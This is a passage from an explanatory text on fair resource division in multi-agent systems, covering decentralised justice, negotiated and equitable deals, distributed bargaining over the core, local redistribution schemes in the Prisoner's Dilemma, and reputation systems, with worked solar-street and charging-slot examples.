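- **Copying satisfied agents, but only when dissatisfied.** This worked less well, especially without pardons. Satisfied agents had no reason to change, including those that were breaking the rules.
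- **Copying or experimenting.** A dissatisfied agent was equally likely to copy a satisfied one or to change its own chance of complying at random. Without pardons, the institution collapsed fairly quickly and the shares became very unequal. With pardons, the institution lasted for millions of rounds and lost only about one agent in every five million.

Lewis and Ekárt consider mixing copying and experimenting the most realistic of the three, since animals also combine the two. An agent that experiments will sometimes break the rules, so an institution that never clears past violations will eventually expel it for violations it committed while learning.

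The compliance measure in the Borda queue also counts every round since the agent joined. An agent that experimented early on would be penalized for the lost points for as long as it stayed, although it would only move down the queue and not be expelled. A group could avoid this by counting compliance over recent rounds only, while keeping the full record of allocations that the equality measures need.

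## How can agents reach a just division without a central allocator?

In the Borda scheme that Pitt and Mertzani teach, the agents vote on the weights, but one member, the head, still serves a single queue. To build the queue, the head needs a record of what every agent has provided, demanded and received. House B can check its own share but has to trust the head about the rest.

The head also has what Pitt and Diaconescu call institutionalised power, meaning that an agent in a designated role can create a fact for the group by declaring it. If the head announces that House C may take 0.5 units, C is then allowed to take them, whereas the same announcement from House B would change nothing. The street therefore has no valid allocation if the head breaks down, or a bad one if the head favours its friends, until the members appoint another.

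In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) define such a system as a group of independent agents, human or artificial, that live under rules they have agreed on and can change, with no outside authority. But they expect the group to still depend on "trustworthy gatekeepers" for its written knowledge.

Researchers have looked for ways for agents to divide a payoff without a central allocator. The agents could each judge how fairly they are treated and share those judgments, trade with one another, or bargain over the whole division by exchanging proposals.

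### Judging fairness locally

Kurka and Pitt (2016) proposed distributed distributive justice, which relies on agents' local interactions to keep shares fair. Each agent still has several kinds of claim, but no central authority adds them up. *Voices of Justice* (Kurka and Pitt, 2016) addresses the problem of finding consensus among so many claims.

Pitt and Diaconescu proposed a related process they call interactional justice. Each agent first judges how the institution has treated it, using its own measures and experience. The agents then discuss these judgements with their contacts in a social network until they form a collective opinion. If that opinion is bad enough, they reform the rules.

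Suppose House B has had three poor nights in a row and rates its treatment at 0.2 out of 1, while its neighbours rate theirs at 0.7 and 0.9. If B relied only on its own rating, it might leave. After talking to the others, it may conclude that the scheme generally works and that it has been unlucky. In a talk on work in progress, Pitt (2017) reported a simulation of agents sharing a scarce resource. The system lasted when the agents formed opinions through a social network and shared values, but would collapse if they relied only on their individual measures.

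Pitt uses "lasted" loosely, to include systems that change and then settle again. The cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called a system quasi-stable if a disruption can move it from one stable arrangement to another. Rawls applied the idea to justice, arguing that when circumstances make a well-ordered society's institutions unjust, its members eventually reform them. A street that replaced its allocation rule after a hard winter and then settled under the new one would be quasi-stable.

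The same discussion could persuade House B to put up with real mistreatment. Like the Gini index, the average of the three ratings doesn't record who keeps losing. It is 0.6 now and would be 0.6 again next month if B were still at the bottom, so a street that reformed its rules only when the average fell below 0.5 would never help B.

Changing the rule also brings back some of the centralisation that local judgement avoids. The households can form an opinion by talking to their neighbours, but a new rule works only if they all adopt the same version.

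Kurka, Pitt and Ober (2019), in *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation*, addressed this difficulty. A group needs enough freedom to change its rules, but not so much that a faction can use that freedom to take over. They looked for a solution in classical Athens, whose democracy lasted for nearly 200 years. In the historian Josiah Ober's account, the Athenians were unusually good at three things:

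- pooling what citizens knew in order to reach a decision (aggregation);
- using common knowledge to coordinate their actions (alignment);
- writing down what had worked, in laws that they could still amend (codification).

Alignment is the least obvious of these. Citizens could follow whoever acted first, a well-informed leader, or a rule they expected others to follow. They could also require a visible commitment, such as turning up to a battle with a weapon. On the solar street, a house could also commit by connecting its battery to the pool before the evening's allocation.

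Kurka and colleagues turned three principles of this kind into procedures for sharing a common pool. Their experiments covered how agents perceive fairness, decide on allocations and punish violations. They report that the procedures gave robust solutions, distributed power fairly and allowed "common sense" in dealing with rule-breakers. They present shared knowledge as a complement to institutions, so their results support sharing the head's power more than abolishing institutions.

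### Breaking a rule for a good reason

A group without a central authority also has to decide how to handle rule violations that seem justified. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober argue that rules sometimes have to be breakable, because breaking one can show that it needs to change. They cite Kurka's work for the idea that a group should tolerate dissent when its practices lead to outcomes that conflict with its shared values.

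Suppose the street's rules forbid any house to take more than its allocation. During a cold spell, a family with a newborn takes an extra 0.1 units and tells the neighbours. Strict enforcement would penalise the family, but it would be more sensible to check whether the residents meant the rule to cover such a case, and perhaps add an exception.

However, House A, which secretly kept back half its power, could also say that it was protesting against an unfair rule. One difference is that the family broke the rule openly, so the neighbours could object or change the rule, which they can't do in response to a violation they don't know about. Openness alone doesn't justify a violation, but neighbours can check for it without a judge.

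Agents may not always need to judge fairness. *Algorithm diversity* (2016) proposes diversity in the agents' algorithms as a decentralised way to nudge a system towards a more equitable state. If every electric car on a street ran the same program, which picked yesterday's cheapest hour, they would all charge in that hour today. Cars with different programs would spread their charging over more hours.

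### Dividing things through local deals

In a second approach, agents start with some division and improve it by making deals. Ulle Endriss, Nicolas Maudet, Fariba Sadri and Francesca Toni set out the main theory in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2006), building on work by Tuomas Sandholm. Their theory covers items that cannot be split, such as the three slots on the shared car charger.

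House A values the afternoon, evening and night slots at 4, 1 and 1 points, House B at 3, 2 and 1, and House C at 2 each. Suppose each point is worth £1, and that A starts with the night slot, B with the afternoon and C with the evening. These slots are worth £1 to A, £3 to B and £2 to C, a total of £6.

A self-interested household accepts a deal only if it gains. Without money, the households here make no exchanges, because any exchange that helps one household hurts another. With side payments, A can buy the afternoon from B.

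| Step | Slots of A, B, C | Payment | Value of slots plus net payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Night, afternoon, evening | None | 1, 3, 2 |
| A and B swap | Afternoon, night, evening | A pays B £2.50 | 1.50, 3.50, 2 |
| B and C swap | Afternoon, evening, night | B pays C £0.50 | 1.50, 4, 2.50 |

The total has risen to £8, the highest any assignment of the slots can give. In general, when side payments are allowed, the participants can all gain from a deal exactly when it raises the total value of everyone's items. They can share any increase, but without one, payments only move money between them, so at least one of them doesn't gain.

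Every acceptable deal therefore raises total welfare. The deals must eventually stop, because there are only finitely many ways to assign the items. They can't stop below the maximum, because one large deal could then move the agents to a better assignment and leave them all better off. So any sequence of such deals ends with the highest total welfare. The proof assumes that agents can pay what they agree to, and that deals can involve any number of agents and items.

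The result is efficient, but it isn't especially fair. House A began with the least and still has the least, and the gap between A and B has grown from £2 to £2.50. B did well because it happened to start with the slot that A wanted most. If the street had given A the afternoon at the beginning, A would have paid nothing for it.

### Deals that help the worst-off

Endriss and colleagues also studied *equitable* deals, which involve no money and raise the lowest utility among the participants. The corresponding theorem is that any sequence of these deals ends with the highest possible egalitarian welfare for the whole group.

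The proof is similar. Each equitable deal leaves every participant better off than the poorest participant was before it, so the group can never return to an earlier assignment. If some other assignment would raise the group's minimum, moving to it must change what the worst-off agents hold, so they participate in the deal and the deal is equitable.

From the starting values of [1, 3, 2], no two households can make an equitable deal. If A and B swap, A rises to 4 but B falls to 1, so the lower of their two values is still 1. A swap between A and C changes neither household's value, and B and C cannot raise their minimum above 2. But if all three rotate their slots, so that A gets the afternoon, B the evening and C the night, the values become [4, 2, 2] and the minimum rises from 1 to 2, which the households could not achieve through equitable deals between pairs alone.

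Self-interested agents can also need deals that involve more than two of them at once. Suppose House C needs two consecutive charging slots for its van. It would pay £5 for both, but a single slot is worth nothing to it. A and B each hold one of the slots, value it at £1, and have no use for a second. C cannot profit by buying from A alone, but it could buy from both at once for £2 each, leaving all three households £1 better off. If C bought A's slot first, B could then demand nearly £5 for the other, and C might lose money overall.

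When the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, self-interested agents can reach the highest total value by selling one item at a time. Otherwise, they may need extremely complicated deals. Endriss and colleagues showed that for any deal that doesn't split into independent parts, some combination of valuations and starting division makes that deal necessary to reach the best outcome. With 10 agents and 20 items, there are 10²⁰ possible assignments, and the theorems don't provide a fast way to find a good one.

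Equitable deals also need agents that will accept a loss so that another can gain. B loses a point in the rotation and C gains nothing, so B would refuse it if it cared only about itself. A designer can program software to accept such deals, but a human neighbour would need to care about A or expect similar treatment later.

### Bargaining by averaging proposals

In another method from cooperative game theory, agents propose complete divisions and gradually bring their proposals together. Bauso and Nedić (2011) developed it in *Dynamic Coalitional TU Games* for games where agents can see only some of the others' proposals. "TU" stands for transferable utility, which means a coalition can divide its earnings in any way.

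At each step t, agent i has a proposal xⁱ(t), which lists a share for everybody. It takes a weighted average of its own proposal and those it can see, and then corrects the average to protect its own interests:

xⁱ(t + 1) = Pᵢ[ aᵢ₁x¹(t) + aᵢ₂x²(t) + … + aᵢₙxⁿ(t) ].

The weight aᵢⱼ is zero if agent i cannot see agent j's proposal. Pᵢ picks the closest division that agent i would accept. An acceptable division must add up to the group's earnings, v(N), and give every coalition S that includes i at least v(S), the amount it could earn on its own. A division that every agent accepts meets this condition for every coalition, so it is in the core.

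In the version of Ada, Ben and Cleo's project that needs all three of them, any smaller group can only keep its own money, which is £10 for Ada, £6 for Ben and £2 for Cleo. Together they have £27 to divide. Each starts by claiming all of it, and they give equal weight to all three proposals.

| Step | Ada's proposal | Ben's proposal | Cleo's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27, 0, 0 | 0, 27, 0 | 0, 0, 27 |
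| 1 | 10, 8.50, 8.50 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |
| 2 | 10, 8.50, 8.50 | 9.33, 8.83, 8.83 | 9.33, 8.83, 8.83 |
| 3 | 10, 8.50, 8.50 | 9.56, 8.72, 8.72 | 9.56, 8.72, 8.72 |

The average of the opening claims is £9 each. Ben and Cleo accept that, but Ada would lose £1, so she raises her share to £10 and takes 50p from each of the others. Ben and Cleo don't check whether Ada makes a loss and learn about her objection only through her proposals. The gap between their offers to her and £10 shrinks by a third at each step, and by the tenth they are offering her within 3p of £10.

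Ada therefore only gets her money back, while Ben gains £2.50 and Cleo £6.50. The Shapley value would have given each a gain of £3. Bargaining stops once nobody has a reason to leave, even if the division is still far from fair.

### When the proposals converge

Bauso and Nedić let the coalitions' values vary randomly from step to step, because agents are often unsure what they could earn elsewhere. The group's total stays fixed, and every other coalition has a maximum value. They proved that the proposals converge, with probability 1, to the same division if these conditions hold:

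- Some division satisfies every coalition even when all their values are at the maximum. Together, such divisions form what later work calls the *robust core*.
- Each agent's weights add up to 1, and so do the weights that all the agents place on any one agent's proposal. Agents always put some weight on their own proposals, and positive weights never fall below a fixed minimum.
- The links between agents may change, but over every period of some fixed length, information can travel from each agent to all the others.
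- The maximum values keep recurring.

The proposals converge to a division in the robust core, so no coalition could gain by leaving, whatever it could have earned alone within the assumed bounds. The proof uses the sum of squared distances from the proposals to any fixed division in the robust core. Averaging never increases this sum and each correction reduces it, so the corrections shrink to zero. As they do, averaging brings the proposals into agreement.

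The conditions on the weights give every agent equal influence in the long run. They also require some coordination, because an agent cannot tell from its own choices whether the weights others place on it add up to 1. Neighbours can ensure this by always giving each other the same weight.

In one of Bauso and Nedić's simulations, three players shared 10 units. Player 1 could earn between 4 and 7 alone, Player 2 could earn between 0 and 3 alone, and every other coalition smaller than the full group earned nothing. The only division in the robust core gives 7 to Player 1, 3 to Player 2 and nothing to Player 3.

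In another simulation, the first two players could earn up to 9 and 5 alone, a total of 14, so no division of 10 units can satisfy both. Bauso and Nedić then had the agents use each coalition's average value so far, and proved that the divisions converge to the core of the average game if the averages settle down and that core leaves some room to spare. The averages approach 6.5 and 2.5, leaving 1 unit to bargain over. Player 1 can get at most 7.5, but the amount it could earn alone is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 9, so its share falls short on at least 30% of draws.

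*Payoff distribution in robust coalitional games on time-varying networks* (Raja and Grammatico, 2020) generalises this bargaining method. An agent doesn't have to choose the nearest acceptable division, as long as each correction brings its proposal closer to all the acceptable ones. The paper also introduces a second method, called payoff allocation, in which an agent keeps part of its old proposal and corrects the rest using the whole core. This requires the values of all the coalitions, while bargaining requires only the values of those that include the agent, which are about half. In a group of 30, that is still more than 500 million coalitions for each agent.

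Both methods were tested on three firms with a joint contract worth 8. Each firm could earn 1 alone. Firm 1 could earn between 2 and 4 with either partner, and Firms 2 and 3 could earn between 3 and 5 together. Payoff allocation ended at [2.4, 3, 2.6] for Firms 1, 2 and 3, and bargaining ended at about [2.33, 2.83, 2.83]. Firms 2 and 3 were in identical positions, so payoff allocation broke the symmetry axiom by paying them different amounts.

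The bargaining result equals the Shapley value with every pair at its maximum, but the method isn't designed to produce that value. If each firm had started by claiming everything and had given equal weight to all three proposals, they would have reached 2.67 each in one step. That division is also in the robust core, so they would have stopped there. Which core division a group reaches can depend on how much weight each agent gives to the others' proposals.

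### Who supplies the values?

Raja and Grammatico also simulated six households that ran their batteries together to save on electricity. Dividing the savings required estimating what each smaller group of households could have saved. An aggregator, a central service that managed the batteries, computed upper and lower bounds for these amounts and sent them to the households, which then bargained among themselves.

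Raja and Grammatico have a good reason for not letting the aggregator divide the money. The core usually contains many divisions, and a biased aggregator could pick one that suited its favourites. The households choose a division from the core instead, but the aggregator's estimates still determine what the core is, and those could be biased too. If the aggregator understated what House A could save elsewhere, A would accept a smaller share.

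Payoff allocation can produce temporary proposals that even the proposer would reject, so rational agents may need a reason to take part. A central authority could provide incentives.

Agents can exploit the bargaining method too. If Ada falsely claimed that she could earn £15 alone, the proposals would settle at £15, £6 and £6, because nobody else checks that constraint. She could do better still by refusing to average and proposing £19 for herself, £6 for Ben and £2 for Cleo at every step. Ben's and Cleo's proposals would move towards hers, since it leaves neither with a loss, and Ada would take the entire £9 profit. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that everyone follows the procedure.

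### How the methods compare

| Method | What an agent has to know | How it could cheat | What the outcome satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local judgement | Its own treatment and its contacts' opinions | Exaggerate its grievances | The group's shared values, if reform works |
| Self-interested deals | What each bundle is worth to it | Hold out for a better price | Highest total welfare |
| Equitable deals | The utilities of everyone in the deal | Pretend to be worse off | Highest minimum welfare |
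| Distributed bargaining | The value of every coalition it could join | Overstate its alternatives or refuse to move | The core |

Self-interested deals require the least trust, because each agent can check that a deal benefits it. Dishonesty can still prevent good deals. House B needed at least £2 to give up the afternoon, and A would have paid up to £3. If B had pretended to need £3.20, A would have refused and both would have missed out on a good deal. Equitable deals are much more vulnerable to lies, because the agents have to compare their utilities, and each agent knows only its own needs.

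If the three houses in the original solar round start from the equal ration, self-interested deals change nothing, because no transfer raises the total. But an equitable deal moves 0.04 units from C to A, which makes their utilities equal.

When the houses bargain without a central allocator, each gets back the power it contributed. Pooling creates no extra utility in a single round, so each house can insist on what it would have had alone, and the core contains only the division of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. House A would be satisfied with that, but House C would have no light for most of the evening. To keep C's lights on, A has to accept less than it could get by leaving, either because it cares about C or because it expects C to help when A's own panels fail.

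## What happens when agents share their surplus only with neighbours?

A designer could make every well-off agent automatically pass on part of its earnings, rather than rely on House A's goodwill towards House C. In *Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, Pinheiro and Santos (2018) simulated such a rule to find out whether it would lead selfish agents to cooperate, and who should receive the money.

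Their agents sit on a network and deal only with the agents they are linked to. A round has three stages:

1. Each agent plays a game with every neighbour and adds up its payoffs.
2. If its total is above a threshold θ, it gives up a fraction α of the surplus. The agents who share this money equally are its beneficiary set, which never includes the giver.
3. Each agent collects its share from every beneficiary set it belongs to.

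The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they earn 1 each, and if both defect, they earn 0. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns 1 − T, where T, the temptation to defect, is more than 1 and at most 2. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

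### The tax that removes the dilemma for two players

With only two players, each is the other's whole beneficiary set. When they make the same choice, they pay each other the same amount and the tax changes nothing. When one defects, the cooperator has a negative payoff and pays nothing, while the defector pays α(T − θ) and keeps T − α(T − θ). Cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting if

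T − α(T − θ) < 1, so α > (T − 1)/(T − θ).

The tax must also make it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. This requires 1 − T + α(T − θ) > 0, which is the same inequality rearranged.

For T = 1.5 and θ = 0.5, the tax has to exceed 0.5/1, or 50%. At 60%, a lone defector keeps 0.9 instead of 1.5, and the cooperator it exploited ends with 0.1 instead of −0.5. Cooperating is now the better choice whether the other agent cooperates (1 is more than 0.9) or defects (0.1 is more than 0).

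The tax required depends heavily on the threshold. With θ = 0, a tax of just over 33% would be enough. With θ = 1, the condition becomes α > 1, so even a 100% tax is not enough. The threshold then exempts as much as a cooperator can earn, so a defector that loses its whole surplus still has 1, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) finds that a large enough transfer of rewards among all the agents always resolves a social dilemma, and calculates the smallest transfer that will do so in a given game.

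### Why a threshold of 1 works on a network

Pinheiro and Santos nevertheless found that cooperation spread on networks with θ = 1. The threshold applies to an agent's total payoff, and an agent with four neighbours plays four games. When T = 1.5, a defector surrounded by four cooperators earns 6 units, of which 5 are taxable, compared with 0.5 of 1.5 in the two-player game.

In the example below, every agent has four neighbours and only one agent defects. The tax is 80%, and the defector's neighbours have no other neighbours in common. The last two rows show what would happen if the money went to randomly chosen agents in a large population.

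| | Defector | Each of its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Earns from four games | 6 | 2.5 |
| Pays in tax | 4 | 1.2 |
| Receives from neighbours | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Ends with, if neighbours share | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Receives from random agents, on average | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Ends with, if random agents share | 4.4 | 3.7 |

With local sharing, the defector does worse than its neighbours whenever the tax is above about 64%. It has made its neighbours poor, so it gets little back from them, while they receive money from the defector and from well-off cooperators further away. With random sharing, everyone expects to receive the same amount. The tax then shrinks the defector's lead from 3.5 to 0.7, but no tax below 100% would put the cooperators ahead.

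Local sharing doesn't make cooperation the best choice everywhere, though. A lone cooperator among defectors would end this round with −1.6, while its neighbours would end with 1.1. Cooperators therefore still need to be near one another, which isn't apparent from the two-player condition.

### What the printed formulas leave out

Pinheiro and Santos describe an agent's final payoff, or fitness, as its accumulated payoff minus what it contributes plus what it receives. But their printed formula starts from (1 − α)(Πᵢ − θ), where Πᵢ is agent i's accumulated payoff, and leaves out θ, the untaxed part. With this formula, two cooperators playing each other with θ = 0.5 would end with 0.5 each, although the paper's payoff table gives them 1 each.

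For agents above the threshold, the missing θ makes no difference to who does better, since all of them lose the same amount. Agents below it are a bigger problem. The formula would give them a negative tax and charge it to their beneficiaries, whereas the text exempts them. A version that matches the text is

fᵢ = Πᵢ − α max(0, Πᵢ − θ) + (the sum of agent i's shares from other agents' contributions).

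The formula for Πᵢ also has a minus sign where it needs a plus, so an agent cooperating with four cooperators at T = 1.5 would earn 8 instead of 4. Pinheiro and Santos also say that each new agent on the uneven networks attaches to three existing ones, which would give an average of about six neighbours, not the reported four. These discrepancies don't prove that the simulations were wrong, but someone repeating them would have to decide which version Pinheiro and Santos ran.

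### What happened among a thousand agents

The simulations had 1,000 agents with an average of four neighbours. On the even networks, all agents had the same number of neighbours. On the uneven ones, most had few and a small number of hubs had many. Half the agents started as cooperators. At each step, a random agent compared its fitness with a neighbour's and copied the neighbour's strategy with probability

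p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(fⱼ − fᵢ))),

where i is the agent, j is the neighbour, and β, set to 1, controls how strongly differences in fitness affect copying. In the example above, the defector would copy a cooperating neighbour with a probability of about 3% without the tax and 71% with it. Each run lasted 2.5 million steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 runs.

With θ = 1 and neighbours as beneficiaries, higher taxes produced more cooperation, and stronger temptation required higher taxes. On uneven networks, some level of tax achieved full cooperation at every level of temptation. Cooperation on even networks required higher taxes. Lowering the threshold at a given tax also let cooperation survive stronger temptation.

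Replacing the neighbours with the same number of random agents drastically reduced cooperation on both kinds of network. This comparison is the best evidence that location matters, because the number of beneficiaries stayed the same. Pinheiro and Santos also extended the sets of beneficiaries to everyone within two, three or four links, and cooperation fell as the sets grew. However, distance and set size changed together in this test. An agent on an even network has up to 160 others within four links, so the money was also spread much more thinly.

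The population sometimes took a hundred times as long to settle on one strategy as it did in other cases. The slowest cases were near the boundary between taxes that produced cooperation and taxes that didn't, so a designer who sets the lowest tax that works may wait a long time for cooperation. Somewhat higher taxes worked faster. Splitting the tax into three, four or five brackets, with higher rates for richer agents, made little difference to cooperation.

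### Local pools and global pools

Two earlier studies support the finding about neighbours. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Social dilemma alleviated by sharing the gains with immediate neighbors*, used the same game on a square grid of 65,536 agents. Agents shared a fraction of all their payoffs, with no threshold. Without sharing, cooperators died out once the temptation to defect, T, exceeded about 1.1. Sharing 20% raised that limit to about 1.2, and sharing 40% to 1.46. When agents shared more than about 70%, cooperators took over at every T up to 2.

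*Effects of income redistribution on the evolution of cooperation* (Pei, Wang and Du, 2016) compared local and global taxes in a public goods game. Each of the 10,000 agents took part in five overlapping groups of five. Under the local tax, each group pooled part of its members' income from that group's game and divided it equally. Under the global tax, everyone paid into one pool for the whole population.

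The local tax increased cooperation, and at high rates everyone could end up contributing even when a giver got back only 0.35 of each unit contributed. The global tax reduced cooperation, gradually at first and then steeply once the rate passed a critical point.

A global pool pays everyone the same, so it shrinks all differences in income by the same proportion, including the defectors' lead over neighbouring cooperators and the lead of cooperative groups over uncooperative ones. Since these agents copy whoever earns more, the effect is much like making them copy more randomly. The local tax narrows the gaps within groups but not between them, so agents on the edge of a cooperative group still have a reason to copy it.

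### More cooperation, but is it fairer?

Pinheiro and Santos also found that redistribution reduced inequality on uneven networks where nearly everyone cooperated. The variance of payoffs fell to as little as 7% of its earlier level. At that level, the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the payoffs, would be about a quarter of what it was.

That result needed a high tax and a high threshold. The threshold had to be high, even though this exempts more income, because a tax with a threshold of zero doesn't change inequality when every agent cooperates. An agent with z neighbours then earns z and pays αz in tax, which is α to each neighbour. It also receives α from each of them, so it gets back all it paid.

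With a positive threshold, agents with few links pay less to the hubs. Consider a hub whose 12 neighbours have 3 links each, and a tax of 50%.

| Threshold | Hub earns | Pays | Receives | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 5.5 | 4 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

A low threshold therefore helps cooperation survive strong temptation to defect, but a high one equalises payoffs more once cooperation is established, so a designer who wants both has to compromise.

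The inequality test covers only cooperating populations on uneven networks. On an even network where everyone uses the same strategy, payoffs are already equal, so there is no inequality to reduce.

Members of each beneficiary set receive equal shares, whatever they contributed. In the earlier example, each neighbour that the defector exploited still paid it 0.3. By the equity principle, the tax also makes the division in the table less fair. The hub cooperated in 12 games and its neighbours in only 3 each, but with a threshold of 3 the hub keeps about 0.63 per game, while its neighbours keep at least 1. Pinheiro and Santos acknowledge that other ways of dividing the money could be fairer, and they suggest that local interaction could also support the trust and reputation on which distributed distributive justice relies.

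More equality does not necessarily make people more cooperative. When Ramalingam and Stoddard (2024), in *Does reducing inequality increase cooperation?*, removed inequality from groups that had experienced it, contributions to the public good did not rise, and the formerly rich kept most of their resources for themselves. In *Redistribution, Growth, and Inequality*, by Cartwright, Horvath and colleagues (2026), redistribution lowered inequality in a public goods game where wealth could grow, without necessarily slowing that growth. Hübner (2025), in *Reciprocity and inequality in social dilemmas*, shows mathematically that when some members' contributions are more productive than others', giving those members more resources can make cooperation easier to sustain, especially in small groups.

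### Why an agent would want to opt out

Agents in Pinheiro and Santos's model can't refuse the tax. If they could, they would face a second dilemma. Suppose everyone cooperates on a network where each agent has four neighbours, with θ = 1 and α = 0.8. Each agent earns 4, pays 2.4 in tax and receives 2.4. An agent that stopped paying but stayed in its neighbours' beneficiary sets would end with 6.4, and each neighbour would drop to 3.4. If enough agents did the same, the tax would disappear and defection would be advantageous again.

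Pinheiro and Santos leave this problem to later research, but they defend the tax with Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. They argue that rational agents would choose the society with redistribution because it has the highest average payoff.

The argument is reasonable if the alternative is universal defection, in which everyone earns nothing, since even the hub would rather have 7.5 than 0. But Rawls used the veil to argue for the difference principle and against maximising the average, so the appeal to average payoffs is closer to utilitarianism than to his theory. The argument also gives agents no reason to keep paying once they know their positions. The hub would have 12 if it stopped paying and everyone else kept cooperating.

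### When people might change places

Real uncertainty about the future can partly replace the veil of ignorance. Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado (2025), in *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics*, studied selfish people who repeatedly decide how much of their income to share with their group. The set of incomes stays fixed, but who earns which can change. Sharing can't last if people never swap incomes, but any chance of swapping allows it to last if they are patient enough.

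For example, let two people have incomes of 0.8 and 0.2, which they pool and split equally. If either withholds anything, they never share again. Let each person's utility be the square root of what they consume, so a lost unit matters more to someone who has little. If each is equally likely to have either income next period, sharing can last provided they value the next period at least 87% as much as the present one. If their incomes swap only one time in ten, they must value it about 96.5% as much.

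A permanent hub has no such reason to share. Neighbours on a solar street might have one if clouds, breakdowns or changes in the family regularly turn a house with spare power into one that needs it. But House A would have only a weak reason if its panels were much larger than everyone else's.

Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado also found that taxes and voluntary sharing can replace each other. Where voluntary sharing can survive, people need less redistribution from the government. A designer who imposed a tax without checking for voluntary sharing might therefore set it too high.

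### Clubs that agents can join or leave

*Stability of Dining Clubs in the Kolkata Paise Problem* (Harlalka, Belmonte and Griffin, 2023) models agents who choose whether to join a group that shares food. There are as many restaurants as agents, but each restaurant serves only one of the agents who turn up. If everyone picks at random, about 63% eat. Members of a dining club choose different restaurants, and those who eat share part of their meal with members who don't.

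When half the population belongs to the club, 79% of members get served, compared with 61% of outsiders. A tax of 21% then gives every member 0.79 of a meal. The tax doesn't change the members' average, so joining is still worthwhile and the club eventually includes everyone. As the club grows, the tax falls because a smaller share of members misses out.

But if every hungry outsider can freeload by posing as a member and taking some of the shared food, the club collapses unless it includes about 58% of the population. Above that level, it grows to include everyone. The club can survive partly because membership brings better coordination as well as a share of the tax. A scheme that only moved money from rich to poor would offer its rich members less.

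*Multi-Group Dynamics with Tolerant Switching in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Harlalka and Griffin, 2025) describes a later model with two clubs, only one of which shared its food. Agents switched clubs when someone in the other club ate sufficiently more often than they did. The sharing club frequently collapsed when agents switched readily, even if hungry members of the other club freeloaded just 2.5% of the time. Without freeloading, the sharing club had a slight advantage, but only when agents' willingness to switch fell within a narrow range.

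Willingness to share can also evolve. In one version of the model in *Evolutionary branching and consistency in human cooperation* (2023), players could redirect part of a joint benefit to consistent cooperators. The population split into volunteers, who redirected more and more, and free-riders, who redirected nothing. Once the reward exceeded the cost of cooperating, the free-riders died out. The rewards then drifted down until free-riders could return.

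*Norm compliance, enforcement, and the survival of redistributive institutions* describes similar trouble in a laboratory experiment where participants were supposed to pay part of their income into a pool for redistribution. Payments lasted only when free-riding was impossible. Some participants with a strong tendency to follow rules kept paying through many periods of losses, but they were too few to sustain the pool.

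### Paying for enforcement, or rewarding cooperators

*Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023) models a population in which part of a tax helps pay for punishing defectors. When agents interact only locally, several strategies can coexist, sometimes by displacing one another in a cycle. Punishment funded this way therefore doesn't always lead everyone to cooperate.

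Another is to pay only agents who cooperate, which also meets the objection that equal shares ignore conduct. In *Should the government reward cooperation?*, by Schweitzer, Verginer and Vaccario (2021), a government taxes everyone's gains and pays a bonus to agents it identifies as cooperators. With standard payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma (5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator), the bonus must exceed

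n(1 + f)/(2p − 1),

where n is the number of games an agent plays per round, f is the fraction of agents who cooperate, and p is the probability that the government identifies an agent correctly.

This formula applies when agents compare their own prospects under the two strategies. The more agents cooperate, the more a defector can gain, so the bonus has to rise. In this case, the government could achieve only a medium level of cooperation. When agents instead compared the gains of cooperators and defectors as groups, the necessary bonus fell as cooperation spread. Once enough agents cooperated to start this process, full cooperation was possible and the government could later lower the tax.

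In the version where agents compare their own prospects, the bonus has to double if the government misjudges one agent in four. If the government does no better than chance, no bonus is large enough.

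## Does reputation make payoffs fairer?

Buyers on an auction site also need to tell cooperators from defectors, but no government does it for them. They form an expectation of how a seller will behave (trust) from what earlier customers have reported (reputation). Reputation systems are known to protect people from cheats and raise total payoffs, but the total can be high even if the same few honest buyers keep getting cheated.

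In 2011, computer scientists tested a more ambitious idea, which they called the fairness emergence hypothesis. It holds that when agents use a good reputation system, the payoffs of similar agents become more equitable, even though nobody sets out to divide them. Similar agents are those with an equal claim to a good outcome, such as two honest traders selling the same goods. "Equitable" is used in Kostreva and Ogryczak's sense, so a division that wastes payoffs to make them equal doesn't count as an improvement. If the hypothesis is true, a group without a central allocator may need only honest reports to make its payoffs fairer.

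### A market with 450 occasional cheats

The simulated market had 1,500 agents. Of these, 1,050 were fair and 450 were unfair, which meant that they cheated at random with a probability of 0.2. Each attempt to trade went as follows:

1. An agent drew three others at random and picked the one with the best reputation, measured as the share of reports about it that were positive.
2. If even the best reputation was too low (below 0.45 for a fair agent or 0.3 for an unfair one), the agent didn't trade and had wasted its attempt.
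3. Otherwise, the two agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma. They used tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, but defected against strangers whose reputation was below a threshold.
4. The agents reported on each other. They always reported good behaviour, but fair agents reported cheating only with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

Agents built up reputations during the first 20 turns, which didn't count towards payoffs. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and measured the area below the generalized Lorenz curve for the fair agents only.

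This area was almost twice as large with the reputation system as without it. It grew faster and ended larger when fair agents reported all cheating than when they reported a fifth of it. The benefit of more reports was already visible in runs with about 60 transactions per agent, compared with about 270 in the long runs.

More reports also shifted payoffs from unfair agents to fair ones, but the total for all agents stayed about the same, so measuring only the total would miss the shift.

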